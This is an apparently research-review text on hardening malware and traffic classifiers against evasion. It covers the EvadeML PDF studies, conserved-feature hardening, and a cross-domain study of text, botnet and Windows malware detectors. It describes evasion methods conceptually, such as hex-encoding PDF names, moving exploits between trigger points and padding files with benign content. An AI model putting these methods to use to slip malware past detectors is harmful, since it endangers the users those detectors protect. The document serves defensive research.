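The PDFRate results changed the study's conclusion. In a draft that covered only SL2013, Tong and colleagues wrote that feature-space models "fall far short of providing effective means to boost classifier robustness." In a draft that added Hidost, they stated the hypothesis that feature-space models are adequate and rejected it. In the published paper, they conclude more narrowly that feature-space methods "appear to have limited effectiveness" for structural detectors but are effective for content-based ones.

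The experiments show that the outcomes differed, but not why. PDFRate measures content rather than structure, but it also has far fewer features than the structural detectors, and the version that Tong and colleagues hardened was the only one of the four detectors with real-valued features. The binary version of PDFRate might have separated these explanations, but it was already robust, so hardening had nothing to improve. The comparison between structure and content therefore rests on two structural detectors and one content detector, and the difference in outcomes could equally be due to binary versus real-valued features.

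The original real-valued PDFRate reads content instead of structure but was as easy to evade as Hidost, so reading content clearly isn't enough to protect a detector. Converting the same 135 features to zeros and ones raised PDFRate's robustness from 2% to 100%. This is probably because EvadeML disguises files by inserting objects, which affects counts more than binary features. Each inserted object can raise a count, and enough insertions may make the counts in a malicious file look like those in a benign one. A binary feature records only whether something is present, so adding fonts to malware that already contains one doesn't change the font feature. The script feature likewise stays at 1 as long as the detector can see the payload's script.

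The same reasoning suggests why SL2013 stayed vulnerable even though its features are also binary. An inserted object can create a path that the file didn't have, and SL2013 checks for thousands of paths, so EvadeML has many more ways to change the feature vector without touching the payload. But the number of features can't be the whole explanation, because Hidost has less than a sixth as many as SL2013 and was only 8 points more robust after feature-space hardening, a difference that could be chance.

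The simulated attacker may also have focused on deleting script paths that the malware needs, as the idealised attacker did against the toy detector. Tong and colleagues tested this explanation by preventing the simulated attacker from changing features that malware must keep. The next section discusses the results.

More realistic simulated attacks seem unlikely to explain why the proxy worked for PDFRate. PDFRate's counts, file size and keyword positions are closely tied to one another. Coordinate greedy search ignores these connections, so many of the vectors it produced probably matched no real PDF. Hardening against them still stopped EvadeML on all 100 seeds. An unrealistic attack can evidently be good enough for training if it exposes the same weaknesses that a real attack would use.

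A clearer test would change one property at a time. For example, a structural detector could count how often each path occurs instead of recording whether it occurs. If feature-space hardening then stopped EvadeML, the form of the features would matter more than whether they describe structure or content.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

With only 100 test seeds, each percentage point is one file. The 95% confidence interval is about 52% to 71% for SL2013's 62%, and about 90% to 98% for the EvadeML-hardened version's 96%, so the gap is much too large to be explained by which seeds were in the test. The smaller gap between PDFRate's 100% after feature-space hardening and 96% after hardening with EvadeML could be due to chance. If the two methods were equally good, the four seeds on which they differed would all favour the same method one time in eight. PDFRate's results show that the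 proxy roughly matched direct hardening, but not that it was better.

The true uncertainty is somewhat larger than these intervals suggest. They treat the seeds as independent, but the seeds aren't fully independent because EvadeML reuses successful edits from one seed on the next, so one discovery can lead to several evasions. The intervals also leave out the randomness of the search and of the choice of 40 retraining seeds. One of the drafts gives 60% instead of 62% for SL2013 and 99% instead of 98% for Hidost, so these figures changed very little between versions.

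The seeds are also an unusual sample of malware. Xu and colleagues selected their 500 from 10,980 malicious PDFs, keeping files whose behaviour the sandbox could recognise reliably. They also excluded any file that their software couldn't take apart and reassemble without breaking it. Some attackers deliberately malform their PDFs to confuse the software detectors use to read them, and these files were among the most likely to be excluded. The results may therefore not apply well to the attackers who already put the most work into evasion.

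All the detectors were SVMs, although the original PDFRate was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. When an SVM like SL2013 learns from a new training example, the effect spreads smoothly over similar files. A decision tree splits files at fixed values of particular features, so the same example could change its decisions on quite different files. The simulated attacker also used only one kind of distance, the sum of the changes to each feature, and the only variation Tong and colleagues reported was their unsuccessful attempt to weight features differently.

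EvadeML can also make only a limited set of edits. It rearranges whole objects and fills the gaps with material from a few benign files, so a detector can stop it by learning to recognise the results. An attacker can make changes that EvadeML doesn't, such as rewriting the script inside an object or spelling its name in hexadecimal.

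## PDF detectors: features that malware must keep, and attacks not seen in training

The simulated attacker in the previous section could delete the script that made a PDF malicious. In *How Robust is Robust ML?*, a version of the same PDF study, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) identified the features the malware needs, barred the simulated attacker from changing them, and hardened the detectors again. They also tested the hardened detectors against five more attacks that had not been used in training.

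### Finding the features that malware needs

A binary feature is conserved if changing it on its own breaks the malicious function. Tong and colleagues find these features by experiment, one malicious file at a time:

1. Delete one object, rebuild the PDF and open it in the Cuckoo sandbox. If the malicious behaviour is gone, the object's path is a candidate. Restore the object and repeat with the next one.
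2. Replace each candidate's object with one from a benign PDF and open the file again. If the malicious behaviour survives, drop the candidate.
3. Record which paths disappear together. Deleting /OpenAction also removes /OpenAction/JS, because the second path runs through the first.

The second step may be too strict. If the benign object sits at the same path as the original, the path still exists, and the malware may need that path even though it doesn't need the original object.

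This produces a separate list for each file, and the lists differ because one piece of malware may need a path that another can do without. An algorithm called Forward Elimination merges them, starting with every path that appears on at least one list. For each path, it counts the files that need it and the files that contain it but don't need it. If the second count is at least β times the first, the algorithm drops the path, along with every path that depends on it. Tong and colleagues set β to 3, so a path that 10 files need is dropped if at least 30 others contain it but don't need it. A path can therefore count as conserved when only a little over a quarter of the files that contain it need it.

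For SL2013, this left 8 of the 6,087 paths:

- /OpenAction, /OpenAction/JS and /OpenAction/S
- /Names, /Names/JavaScript, /Names/JavaScript/Names and /Names/JavaScript/Names/JS
- /Pages

Four of the eight features involve JavaScript. The others support the script; removing /Names or /Pages, for example, can stop it from running. Hidost, which merges equivalent paths, has the same list without /OpenAction/S.

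PDFRate doesn't use paths, so Tong and colleagues deleted each path the malware needs from each file and noted which features in PDFRate's binary version fell from 1 to 0. Merging the results left four features: two that record JavaScript keywords, one for pages and one called count_box_other. This method can pick up features the malware doesn't need, since a feature may fall to 0 just because it describes the same object as something the malware does need.

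### Why statistical selection misses them

Letting a learning algorithm pick the important features from the training data would take much less effort. Tong and colleagues tried this with a linear SVM and an L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the classifier's weights and so drives most of them to zero. They adjusted the penalty until the number of features with nonzero weights matched the number of conserved features.

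| Detector | Conserved features | Found by a selection of the same size | Features selected before all the conserved ones are included |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 8 | 3 | 510 |
| Hidost | 7 | 3 | 154 |
| PDFRate, binary | 4 | 1 | 83 |

For PDFRate, the selection had to take in 83 of 135 features before it contained the four that the sandbox had found.

The penalty keeps features that separate malicious files from benign ones, but malware can depend on things that both kinds of file contain, such as pages. A good sign of malware, such as the missing author name mentioned earlier, can also have nothing to do with how the malware works.

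A version of SL2013 that used only the eight conserved paths withstood every EvadeML attack, while one that used the eight statistically selected features did poorly. But the conserved-path version was bad at detecting ordinary malware. It missed 11% of malicious files when its threshold was set to flag 4% of benign ones. A rule that flags every PDF containing JavaScript also withstands EvadeML, and it misses 14% at the same false-alarm rate. Tong and colleagues considered both detectors impractical. They instead let the detector keep all its features and used the conserved ones to restrict the simulated attacker.

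### Hardening with the conserved features held fixed

The amended attacker has the same objective as before and one extra rule:

minimise f(x) + λ·c(x_M, x), subject to xᵢ = x_M,ᵢ for every i in S

Here S is the set of conserved features, each of which must keep the value it had in the original malware. The search method and the retraining loop are unchanged, and λ is 0.005. Tong and colleagues also tried a smaller S containing only the features that involve JavaScript, reasoning that an expert would naturally choose those.

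| Detector | Attacker may change anything | JavaScript features fixed | All conserved features fixed | Hardened with EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 62% | 100% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 70% | 53% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate, binary | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not needed |

Holding all the conserved features fixed raised evasion robustness against EvadeML by 25 points for SL2013 and 30 for Hidost. This closed most of the gap to direct hardening for SL2013 and all of it for Hidost. SL2013 also performed much better on undisguised files than it had after hardening against the unrestricted attacker. Binary PDFRate was already fully robust to EvadeML, but with the features fixed it caught more malware at low false-positive rates.

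The JavaScript results are harder to explain. Both structural detectors had the same four JavaScript paths fixed, yet SL2013 reached 100% and Hidost only 53%, which is lower than Hidost reached with nothing fixed. Also fixing /Names, /OpenAction and /Pages raised Hidost to 100%, but nearly the same addition lowered SL2013 to 87%. Tong and colleagues call their evidence on small variations in the set of fixed features "mixed". They give one figure for each detector, and the simulated attack starts from random points, so some of these differences might disappear if the detectors were trained again.

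### How a weaker training attacker could produce a stronger detector

Every vector open to the restricted attacker is also open to the unrestricted one. If a detector caught all of the unrestricted attacker's vectors, it would also catch all of the restricted attacker's, and holding features fixed could not help. Since it did help, the detectors hardened against the unrestricted attacker must have missed some vectors they were trained to catch.

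One explanation is that training on impossible examples makes a detector rely less on useful evidence. For example, in a training set of 100 malicious files that all contain a script and 100 benign files of which four do (roughly the share Tong and colleagues found), every file without a script is benign. If the unrestricted attacker deletes the script from each malicious file, and the resulting 100 vectors are added to the training data as malicious, then 100 of the 196 items without a script are malicious. The absence of a script is now nearly useless as a sign that a file is harmless, so the detector has to rely more on other features, many of which EvadeML can change. If the attacker must keep the scripts, adding 100 vectors leaves all the items without a script benign and makes 200 of the 204 items with a script malicious, so a script becomes stronger evidence that a file is malicious.

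This explanation is an inference. Tong and colleagues report the improvement but don't examine what the detectors learned or how many training vectors lacked a script.

Its first step has independent support from *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019). Chen and colleagues attacked 13 neural networks that used features like Hidost's, and let the attack change any feature. The networks caught only 0.62% of the altered vectors on average. Chen and colleagues then rebuilt 495 of the vectors as real PDFs by deleting or inserting the corresponding objects. The networks recognised the rebuilt file in 35% of the attacks. Only about one in eleven of the files that got past a network still worked as malware, so 94% of the attacks failed overall. A second unrestricted attack, on classifiers built from decision trees, evaded them with every vector, but none of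 the rebuilt files was malicious because the attack had deleted the exploit each time. The rebuilding was crude, so a more careful attacker might have saved some of these files. Still, unrestricted attacks on structural features clearly tend to delete what the malware needs.

The second step, that training on such vectors does harm, is less certain. The improvement on ordinary files is consistent with it, because script-free vectors labelled malicious are close to harmless documents. Hidost's 53% is not, since fixing the JavaScript paths should have removed the worst of the impossible examples. Some remained because the attacker could still switch off /OpenAction while /OpenAction/JS stayed on, which no real file can match. But SL2013 had the same loophole and scored 100%, so the loophole alone probably doesn't explain Hidost's result.

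Alternatively, the impossible examples may do no harm and merely take the place of better ones. Retraining adds only the vectors that the attack settles on. If deleting the script is the easiest way to lower the score, the attack will keep doing that, and the training set will contain few examples of malware that keeps its script and surrounds it with benign content, which is what EvadeML produces. Training a detector on both sets of examples together could distinguish the two explanations. That detector should be less robust than one trained on the restricted attacker's examples alone if impossible examples do harm, and about as robust if they only displace better ones.

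### Five attacks that played no part in training

All the results so far come from tests with EvadeML. To see whether the protection extended further, Tong and colleagues ran five other attacks:

- Mimicry makes a malicious PDF resemble a benign one. It tries 30 benign targets for each file, injects content to match their PDFRate features, and keeps the result that scores best.
- Mimicry+ picks the 30 files that the detector under attack considers most benign, and discards any result that no longer works in the sandbox.
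- MalGAN trains one neural network to add features to malware and a second to imitate the detector, so that the first can learn what gets through.
- Reverse Mimicry starts from the other end and puts a malicious script into a benign PDF. Tong and colleagues took 500 existing files of this kind and used the 376 that showed malicious behaviour in the sandbox.
- The custom attack is the hexadecimal rewriting of names described earlier, which hides them from the Mimicus feature extractor.

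The original Mimicry attack did little damage to the detectors hardened with EvadeML. The improved version and Reverse Mimicry did a great deal, as the evasion robustness figures from the paper and from a 2019 talk by Tong and colleagues show:

| Attack and detector | Hardened with EvadeML | Hardened in feature space | Same, with conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicry+, PDFRate real-valued | 6% | 100% | – |
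| Mimicry+, PDFRate binary | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse Mimicry, SL2013 | 25% | 69% | 89% |
| Reverse Mimicry, Hidost | 28% | 47% | 97% |
| Reverse Mimicry, PDFRate real-valued | 32% | 100% | – |
| Reverse Mimicry, PDFRate binary | 97% | 98% | 100% |

(For binary PDFRate, the first column is the original detector, which EvadeML could not evade. Conserved features exist only for binary detectors.)

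After hardening with EvadeML, real-valued PDFRate withstood 96% of EvadeML's attacks but only 6% of Mimicry+'s. In most tests, the EvadeML-hardened detectors withstood none of MalGAN's attacks, while all three binary detectors hardened with conserved features held fixed withstood all of them.

Hardening on a real attack therefore protected these detectors against that attack and sometimes against little else. This is probably because EvadeML drew on the same three benign files in training and testing, while Mimicry+ and MalGAN add different content. The simulated attacker could switch on any feature, so its examples were more varied. Hardening with a version of EvadeML that drew on hundreds of benign files, or on several real attacks at once, would test this explanation.

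The Reverse Mimicry results also bear on why training against the weaker attacker can work better. A Reverse Mimicry file is a normal document with a script in it. The restricted attacker produces something similar when it keeps the script and makes everything else look more benign, whereas the unrestricted attacker may drop the script. Consistent with this, fixing the conserved features raised Hidost's score on these files from 47% to 97%. Even the version of Hidost with only the JavaScript paths fixed, which scored 53% against EvadeML, caught 93% of them. It had evidently learned to detect scripts in otherwise normal documents, so EvadeML probably exploited a different weakness.

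### How much the five attacks prove

The detectors failed worst against MalGAN, but Tong and colleagues never turned its feature vectors into PDFs. They count it as a realizable attack because it only adds features, and an attacker can add a path to a PDF by adding the corresponding objects. That is reasonable for SL2013 and Hidost but less obvious for PDFRate, where one added object can change several features at once. Mimicry+ and Reverse Mimicry did use working files, so the case against relying on EvadeML alone doesn't depend on MalGAN.

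The Reverse Mimicry files have a different weakness. According to Chen and colleagues, the attack inserts the same JavaScript into many benign documents, so the 376 files are more like one attack repeated in different documents. They also predate the hardened detectors, so they weren't designed to evade them. Chen and colleagues built their own version by putting 250 different payloads into a benign file. Four of the six models they tested caught none of the resulting files, and the best caught only 51%. None of these models had been hardened with conserved features, so the result doesn't contradict Tong and colleagues, but it suggests that the choice of payloads and host documents matters a lot.

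The strangest result came from the custom attack, which hides the four conserved features of binary PDFRate. A detector that used only those four features caught nothing, but the detector hardened with them held fixed caught 98%, even though its simulated attacker had never been allowed to remove them. When no features were held fixed, the binary and real-valued PDFRate detectors hardened against feature-space attacks both caught 100%. Real-valued PDFRate hardened with EvadeML caught 30%.

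For the unrestricted attacker, the explanation is that hiding the names produces script-free vectors, and the detector had already trained on similar ones. For the restricted attacker, the explanation may be that the custom attack changes so little. It renames a few entries and adds no benign content, so PDFRate's other 131 features still describe a typical malicious PDF, and a hardened detector can rely on those. An attacker who hid the names and also added benign content, as Mimicry+ does, would remove both kinds of evidence, but none of the five attacks does both.

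Some of the Reverse Mimicry scripts sit at the unlisted paths described earlier, so the versions of SL2013 and Hidost that used only conserved features missed 16% and 21% of the files, respectively. Tong and colleagues took this as a sign that structural detectors may be inherently difficult to harden. The fully hardened versions missed 11% and 3%, presumably because they detected the files through other features.

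### When the malware can do without a conserved feature

The test for conserved features changes one object at a time, but malware may respond differently to two changes at once. Suppose a PDF can launch its script from either of two places. Deleting one leaves the other working, so the test marks neither as needed, even though the malware has to keep one of them. The test can also mark a feature as needed when the attacker could replace it, which is a more dangerous mistake for a defender. For example, a script may stop working when the attacker deletes its trigger, then work again when the attacker adds a trigger somewhere else.

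Chen and colleagues built an attack that moves the exploit between trigger points in the PDF, and tested it on a monotone classifier, which added content cannot fool. By moving the exploit and deleting objects, the attack evaded the classifier on every file, changing at most ten features and in the easiest case only one. EvadeML can't move the exploit this way because everything it inserts comes from benign files, so a detector can score 100% against EvadeML and still be vulnerable to this attack.

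Moving a script from /OpenAction to /Names would turn some of SL2013's conserved features off and others on. The restricted attacker can do neither, because the rule keeps absent conserved features at 0 and present ones at 1. The real attacker can therefore reach vectors that the training attack cannot. The choice of β adds more such vectors, because a feature can count as conserved even if most of the malware containing it could lose it. Chen and colleagues did not try the exploit-moving attack on a detector hardened with conserved features, so how much this matters in practice is unknown.

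The results also depend on the software in the sandbox. Chen and colleagues point out that many PDF readers can decode a script without a correct length field, so malware authors can delete the field. A stricter reader would require it. If the defender's sandbox runs a stricter reader than the victim's computer, some features that the attacker can remove will look conserved.

Finally, the method works only with binary features. In real-valued PDFRate, a malicious file with three scripts may need only one of them, so holding the count at three would rule out changes that leave the malware working. Requiring a minimum value might work better. Tong and colleagues left the definition for real-valued features to future work, but they suggest the idea could also apply in other binary settings, such as links and attachments in spam or the commands a database attack must contain.

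### False alarms and later comparisons

With the threshold fixed at 0, some of the robustness in these tests may again come from higher scores for all files, including benign ones. The Reverse Mimicry results are especially susceptible to this effect because the files in that attack are mostly benign. The study's accuracy figures on ordinary files don't rule it out, since they measure how well a detector ranks files, not how many false alarms it raises at a threshold of 0.

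Tong and colleagues' hardened classifier may have a high false-positive rate. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) put it at 4.96% in *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*. The simple rule of flagging every PDF with JavaScript also withstood EvadeML, and it raised false alarms on 4% of benign files in the original study. The two rates are only roughly comparable because they come from different tests, and the hardened classifier may still catch more of the malware that doesn't use JavaScript. Liu and colleagues also say that the conserved features came from expert experience, but Tong and colleagues did not find them that way.

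Retraining on real attacks can also raise the false-positive rate. Chen and colleagues cite a follow-up to the EvadeML study in which adversarial training pushed it as high as 85%. They argue that without a limit on how much the training examples may differ from the original malware, the examples end up looking like benign files.

Liu and colleagues changed the features instead of the training attack. Their detector translates each PDF object into text resembling assembly code, uses a language model to turn that text into numbers, and classifies the network of references between objects. They report that it withstood all the attacks in their strongest realizable test with a false-positive rate of 0.07%. They describe Tong and colleagues' classifier as comparably robust, so by their account the two differ mainly in how many harmless files they block.

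## Text, botnet traffic and Windows malware compared in one study

The PDF experiments covered a single file format, and the outcome depended on the detector. In a study presented at the 2023 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Dyrmishi and colleagues examined the same question for text classification, botnet traffic detection and Windows malware detection. (A botnet is a network of hijacked computers controlled by one operator.) Hardening against unrealistic attacks, which take little compute to generate, completely stopped the realistic attack on botnet detection, helped somewhat with text and made almost no difference for Windows malware.

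### How the study paired its attacks

The researchers needed public data and a realistic attack with working code for each problem, and few fields had both. They assumed that the defender either doesn't have the attacker's tool or can't run it often enough for training, but can run a computationally light attack thousands of times.

| | Text | Botnet traffic | Windows malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Rotten Tomatoes, Tweet Offensive, AG News | Neris, Rbot, Virut | One collection of 17,584 programs |
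| Classifier | DistilBERT, a small language model | Neural network | Random forest |
| Cheap attacks for hardening | DeepWordBug | PGD | PGD and two versions of MoEvA2 |
| Realistic attacks for testing | TextFooler, PWWS | FENCE | AIMED |

Each problem has its own kind of classifier, so a difference between two columns could come from the data, the attacks or the classifier.

### Training on misspellings to stop synonyms

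DeepWordBug finds the words that most influence the classifier and changes letters in them, so that "poorly executed comedy" might become "pKorly executed comedy". TextFooler also ranks words by influence but replaces them with words of similar meaning, and might produce "faintly executed comedy". PWWS also substitutes synonyms, but uses a different method to select which words to replace and in what order.

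Dyrmishi and colleagues call DeepWordBug unrealistic because a realistic text attack should preserve meaning and grammar and not look suspicious. In their test, a proofreading service eliminated 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful attacks but only 7.31% of TextFooler's.

They hardened each model by training it on ordinary text for one epoch (a full pass through the training data) and on attacked text for four more. The last column below gives the gain from DeepWordBug as a share of the gain from TextFooler.

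| Dataset and test attack | Not hardened | Hardened with DeepWordBug | Hardened with TextFooler | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes, TextFooler | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% | 31% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, PWWS | 12.22% | 19.57% | 27.51% | 48% |
| Tweet Offensive, TextFooler | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% | 24% |
| Tweet Offensive, PWWS | 18.45% | 28.01% | 44.95% | 36% |
| AG News, TextFooler | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% | 12% |
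| AG News, PWWS | 32.37% | 39.87% | 45.72% | 56% |

Training on DeepWordBug protects better against PWWS than training on TextFooler does. Testing with PWWS is the fairer comparison because neither hardened model had trained on it, although TextFooler still has the advantage of being a synonym attack like PWWS. Training on the same attack used for testing didn't achieve much either. After training on TextFooler, the Rotten Tomatoes model still misclassified 82% of TextFooler's attacks.

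The researchers extended DeepWordBug training to 20 epochs, which quadrupled the number of attacked texts, but robustness fluctuated and never reached the level that TextFooler training had reached in five. They think DeepWordBug's examples are not varied enough. To measure variety, they added up the distances between the model's internal representation of each attacked text and the average representation for that attack. The total was 72% higher for TextFooler on positive film reviews, but only 6% higher on inoffensive tweets. Because the score is a sum, an attack that succeeds on more texts also gets a higher total, even if its examples are no more varied.

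The text experiments compare two ways of changing a real message, so they don't test a feature-space attack. DeepWordBug edits the text itself, and people can still read the result, which is why spammers use misspellings like "claerance". The experiments resemble the PDF tests in which a detector hardened with EvadeML was tested against an attack it hadn't been trained on.

### Botnet detectors hardened with impossible traffic

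The botnet data come from CTU-13, a set of recordings of ordinary and botnet traffic on a university network. The features include counts of bytes, packets and connections at each port, and many depend on one another. If two of the features are the number of connections and the average number of bytes per connection, their product must equal the total number of bytes.

FENCE respects these relations. In each step, it does the following:

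1. It finds the feature whose change would move the classifier's score fastest.
2. It changes that feature by some amount δ.
3. It recalculates the related features so that the rules still hold.
4. It searches for a value of δ that keeps the total change within a distance limit.

PGD changes all the features it is allowed to change and ignores the relations between them. When Dyrmishi and colleagues checked both attacks' examples against a list of written rules, all of FENCE's passed and none of PGD's did.

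| Botnet | Robustness to FENCE: not hardened | Hardened with PGD | Hardened with FENCE | AUC: not hardened | Hardened with PGD | Hardened with FENCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% | 96.6% |
| Rbot | 84.85% | 100% | 100% | 63.5% | 63.5% | 59.6% |
| Virut | 70.84% | 100% | 100% | 80.0% | 78.8% | 71.9% |

Neris provides most of the evidence. The other two detectors already withstood most attacks, and the one for Rbot was barely better than guessing, which would give an AUC of 50%. On all three, PGD protected as well as FENCE and cost less accuracy on ordinary traffic. (The study's text gives slightly lower robustness figures in places, such as 99.7%.)

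As with the PDF detectors, higher scores for all traffic could explain some of the 100%, and AUC wouldn't show the extra false alarms. Only 0.74% of the Neris examples are botnet traffic, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce more false alarms than there are botnet examples.

The coverage argument gives one possible, simple explanation for the transfer. The researchers gave PGD and FENCE the same distance limit in training, and FENCE follows extra rules, so the region PGD searched contained every vector that FENCE was allowed to produce. Training on PGD's examples still can't guarantee that the detector classifies all those vectors correctly, because the researchers had PGD stop as soon as it fooled the detector.

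Both attacks also exploited the same weakness, making their largest change to feature 591, the number of bytes sent from port 443, which normally carries encrypted web traffic. PGD changed hundreds of other features slightly, while FENCE significantly changed only one other. Training on either attack would make the detector rely less on that byte count.

FENCE is a constrained feature-space attack. Its design is supposed to ensure that someone could produce traffic that matches the modified features, but the study didn't generate any, and the researchers knew of no attack on botnet detectors that did. So the botnet result shows that hardening against an unconstrained feature-space attack also protected the classifier against a constrained one. A botnet operator also has no reason to stay within the distance limit.

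### Windows malware

Only the Windows malware experiment tests feature-space hardening against an attack on real files. The attack, AIMED, changes a Windows program in ways that shouldn't affect what it does, runs each variant in a sandbox, and breeds new variants from the ones that still work and get a less suspicious score from the detector. Each example in the study had ten changes.

The detector was a random forest with 24,222 features, including the libraries and functions a program imports, the layout of its sections, and how often each byte value occurs. A random forest has no gradient for PGD to follow, so Dyrmishi and colleagues trained a neural network of similar accuracy, ran PGD against it, and added the results to the forest's training data. They also used MoEvA2, a genetic search for small changes that fool the classifier and obey written rules. For example, the number of individual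 imports marked as present can't exceed the feature that records total imports. As a control, they ran MoEvA2 without the rules.

| Hardened with | Examples that obey the rules | Accuracy on ordinary files | Robustness to AIMED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 90.60% | 76.25% |
| PGD | 0% | 90.60% | 76.83% |
| MoEvA2 without rules | 2% | 90.71% | 75.35% |
| MoEvA2 | 100% | 90.60% | 75.75% |
| AIMED | 100% | 91.20% | 95.24% |

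The test used about 1,070 malicious programs, so the improvement from hardening with PGD amounts to roughly six programs. Hardening with the three feature-space attacks had no effect distinguishable from chance, while hardening with AIMED cut successful evasions by four fifths.

The 95.24% may overstate how well direct hardening works. AIMED changed 266 features in every example, and the forest may have learned to recognise these changes, which could be side effects of how AIMED edits files. A different editing tool might not produce them. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested a second realistic attack on text (PWWS), but not on malware.

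Increasing the number of feature-space examples from 1,500 to 6,000 did not change robustness. From this and the text results, the researchers conclude that if a fast attack doesn't help on a small scale, no amount of computing will make it help. The increase was modest, since PGD is much faster than AIMED and could have generated many more examples. Still, if the first 6,000 made no difference, more of the same kind probably wouldn't either. A better use of the time would be to vary the attack, for instance by letting it make much larger changes.

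### Direction and aggressiveness

To explain why the three problems came out so differently, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the changes that the cheap and the realistic attacks make to the same item. Suppose the item has vector x, the cheap attack moves it by δ, and the realistic attack moves it by δ′. Cosine similarity measures whether the two moves point the same way:

cos(δ, δ′) = (δ · δ′) / (‖δ‖ ‖δ′‖)

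It is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. The length of the moves doesn't affect it. Length enters through a second measure, which the researchers call aggressiveness:

aggressiveness = D(x, x + δ) / D(x, xₙₙ)

D is the Euclidean distance, and xₙₙ is the nearest unaltered item in the attacker's target class that the classifier labels correctly. For malware, xₙₙ is the closest benign program. An aggressiveness of 0.5 means the attack moved the item by half the distance to that program.

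The researchers conclude that unrealistic examples help only if they go in the same direction as realistic ones, are similarly aggressive and change the same features. Setting the averages beside the results gives this:

| Data | Cheap attack | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness: cheap | Aggressiveness: realistic | Share of direct hardening's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | PGD | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 100% |
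| Rbot | PGD | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 100% |
| Virut | PGD | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 100% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | DeepWordBug | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 31% |
| Tweet Offensive | DeepWordBug | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 24% |
| Windows malware | PGD | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | 3% |

Malware differs from the other cases on both measures, as the explanation requires. But the measures don't separate complete transfer from partial transfer. Neris has the lowest similarity of the first five rows and full protection, while Tweet Offensive has a higher similarity and got only a quarter of the possible gain. Ranking by aggressiveness also gives the wrong order. DeepWordBug closely matches TextFooler, whereas FENCE moves Neris traffic about four times as far as PGD does. The researchers describe that difference, 0.37, as low, but it is low only in absolute terms, not as a ratio.

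Part of the problem is that x is the classifier's input for botnets and malware, but the representation in the model's last hidden layer for text. The decision depends directly on that representation, so an attack that flips a decision between two classes has to push it from one class towards the other. Any two successful attacks will therefore look similar there, even if one misspells words and the other replaces them. Values of 0.89 and 0.92 may be weak evidence that DeepWordBug resembles TextFooler.

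AIMED's average of 42.26 may be misleading. It implies that AIMED moves a piece of malware, on average, 42 times as far as the distance to the nearest correctly labelled benign program. The reported standard deviation is 0 for AIMED and 629.34 for MoEvA2, whose average is 0.02. A few thousand positive ratios averaging 0.02 can't vary that much, so the two standard deviations are probably swapped. If so, a small number of enormous ratios make up most of AIMED's average. This would happen if some malware had a near-twin among the benign programs, because the distance to xₙₙ would be tiny. AIMED probably does move files much further than PGD, but the difference for a typical file may be much smaller than the averages suggest.

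### The wrong kind of change, or too small a change?

The Windows attacks differ from PGD's changes in both direction and size, so the averages can't show which difference made hardening fail. If PGD's changes were only too small, a defender could easily fix the problem by making them larger. If they were the wrong kind, the defender would have to replace PGD with a method that accounts for how programs work.

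The small size of PGD's changes could alone explain its failure. Dyrmishi and colleagues tried a range of distance limits and found that PGD's largest change stopped growing once the limit reached 0.1, when it was still far smaller than AIMED's largest change. This is probably because PGD had already fooled the substitute network. An example that has moved only 2% of the way to the nearest benign program is still very close to the malware it came from. Training on such an example corrects the forest at best near that malware, and not in the distant region where AIMED's files end up.

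MoEvA2 also seems to make the wrong kind of change. With or without its rules, it altered only the features that record byte frequencies. AIMED changed some of those, but also many features that describe imported functions. Even if MoEvA2's changes had been ten times larger, training on them would not have prepared the forest for changes to imports. PGD changed nearly all the features, including those for imported libraries, which AIMED never changes. Curiously, PGD and both versions of MoEvA2 have the same average similarity to AIMED, 0.39, even though they change very different features.

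A fairly simple experiment could separate the two explanations. The defender would scale each PGD change to the length of AIMED's change to the same file, without changing its direction, and retrain the forest. If robustness to AIMED rose, the size of the PGD changes was the obstacle, whereas if it stayed at 76%, the obstacle was their direction. The botnet results suggest that a moderate shortfall in size does no harm, since hardening with PGD protected fully against attacks whose changes were four times as large, but they don't show what happens when the gap is far larger.

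### Attacks on tables with written rules

The computation AIMED requires is one reason later researchers turned to constrained feature-space attacks. In *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) cite the three-domain study as suggesting that such attacks can replace real ones for assessing robustness, with a fraction of the computation. The malware results hardly support that claim, because MoEvA2 satisfied every constraint, yet hardening against it gave no protection against AIMED. The botnet results support the claim better, but the "realistic" attack there was itself a constrained feature-space attack.

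Their work concerns tabular data, in which each item is a row of named values, as in a loan application. The rules say which values an attacker can change, what range and type each value has, and how values relate. For example, an applicant can't have more open accounts than accounts in total. To let an attack use such a rule, the researchers turn it into a penalty that is zero when the rule holds and grows with the size of the violation:

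penalty = max(0, open accounts − total accounts)

An applicant with 12 open accounts but only 10 accounts in total would have a penalty of 2. CPGD, a constrained version of PGD, subtracts the penalties from the loss that it tries to maximise. It was a weak attack because the search often got stuck among rows that broke the rules. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) introduced an improved version, CAPGD, which shortens the steps when progress stalls, adds a random starting point, and repairs the row after each step by recalculating any value that the others determine. Against one network that detects phishing links, CPGD reduced accuracy from 93.6% to 91.9%, and CAPGD reduced it to 10.9%. The paper's strongest attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first and then uses the slower MoEvA2 search on the rows that CAPGD couldn't get past the classifier. *On the Robustness of Tabular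 Foundation Models* (2025) has since used the same two attacks on large pretrained models for tables.

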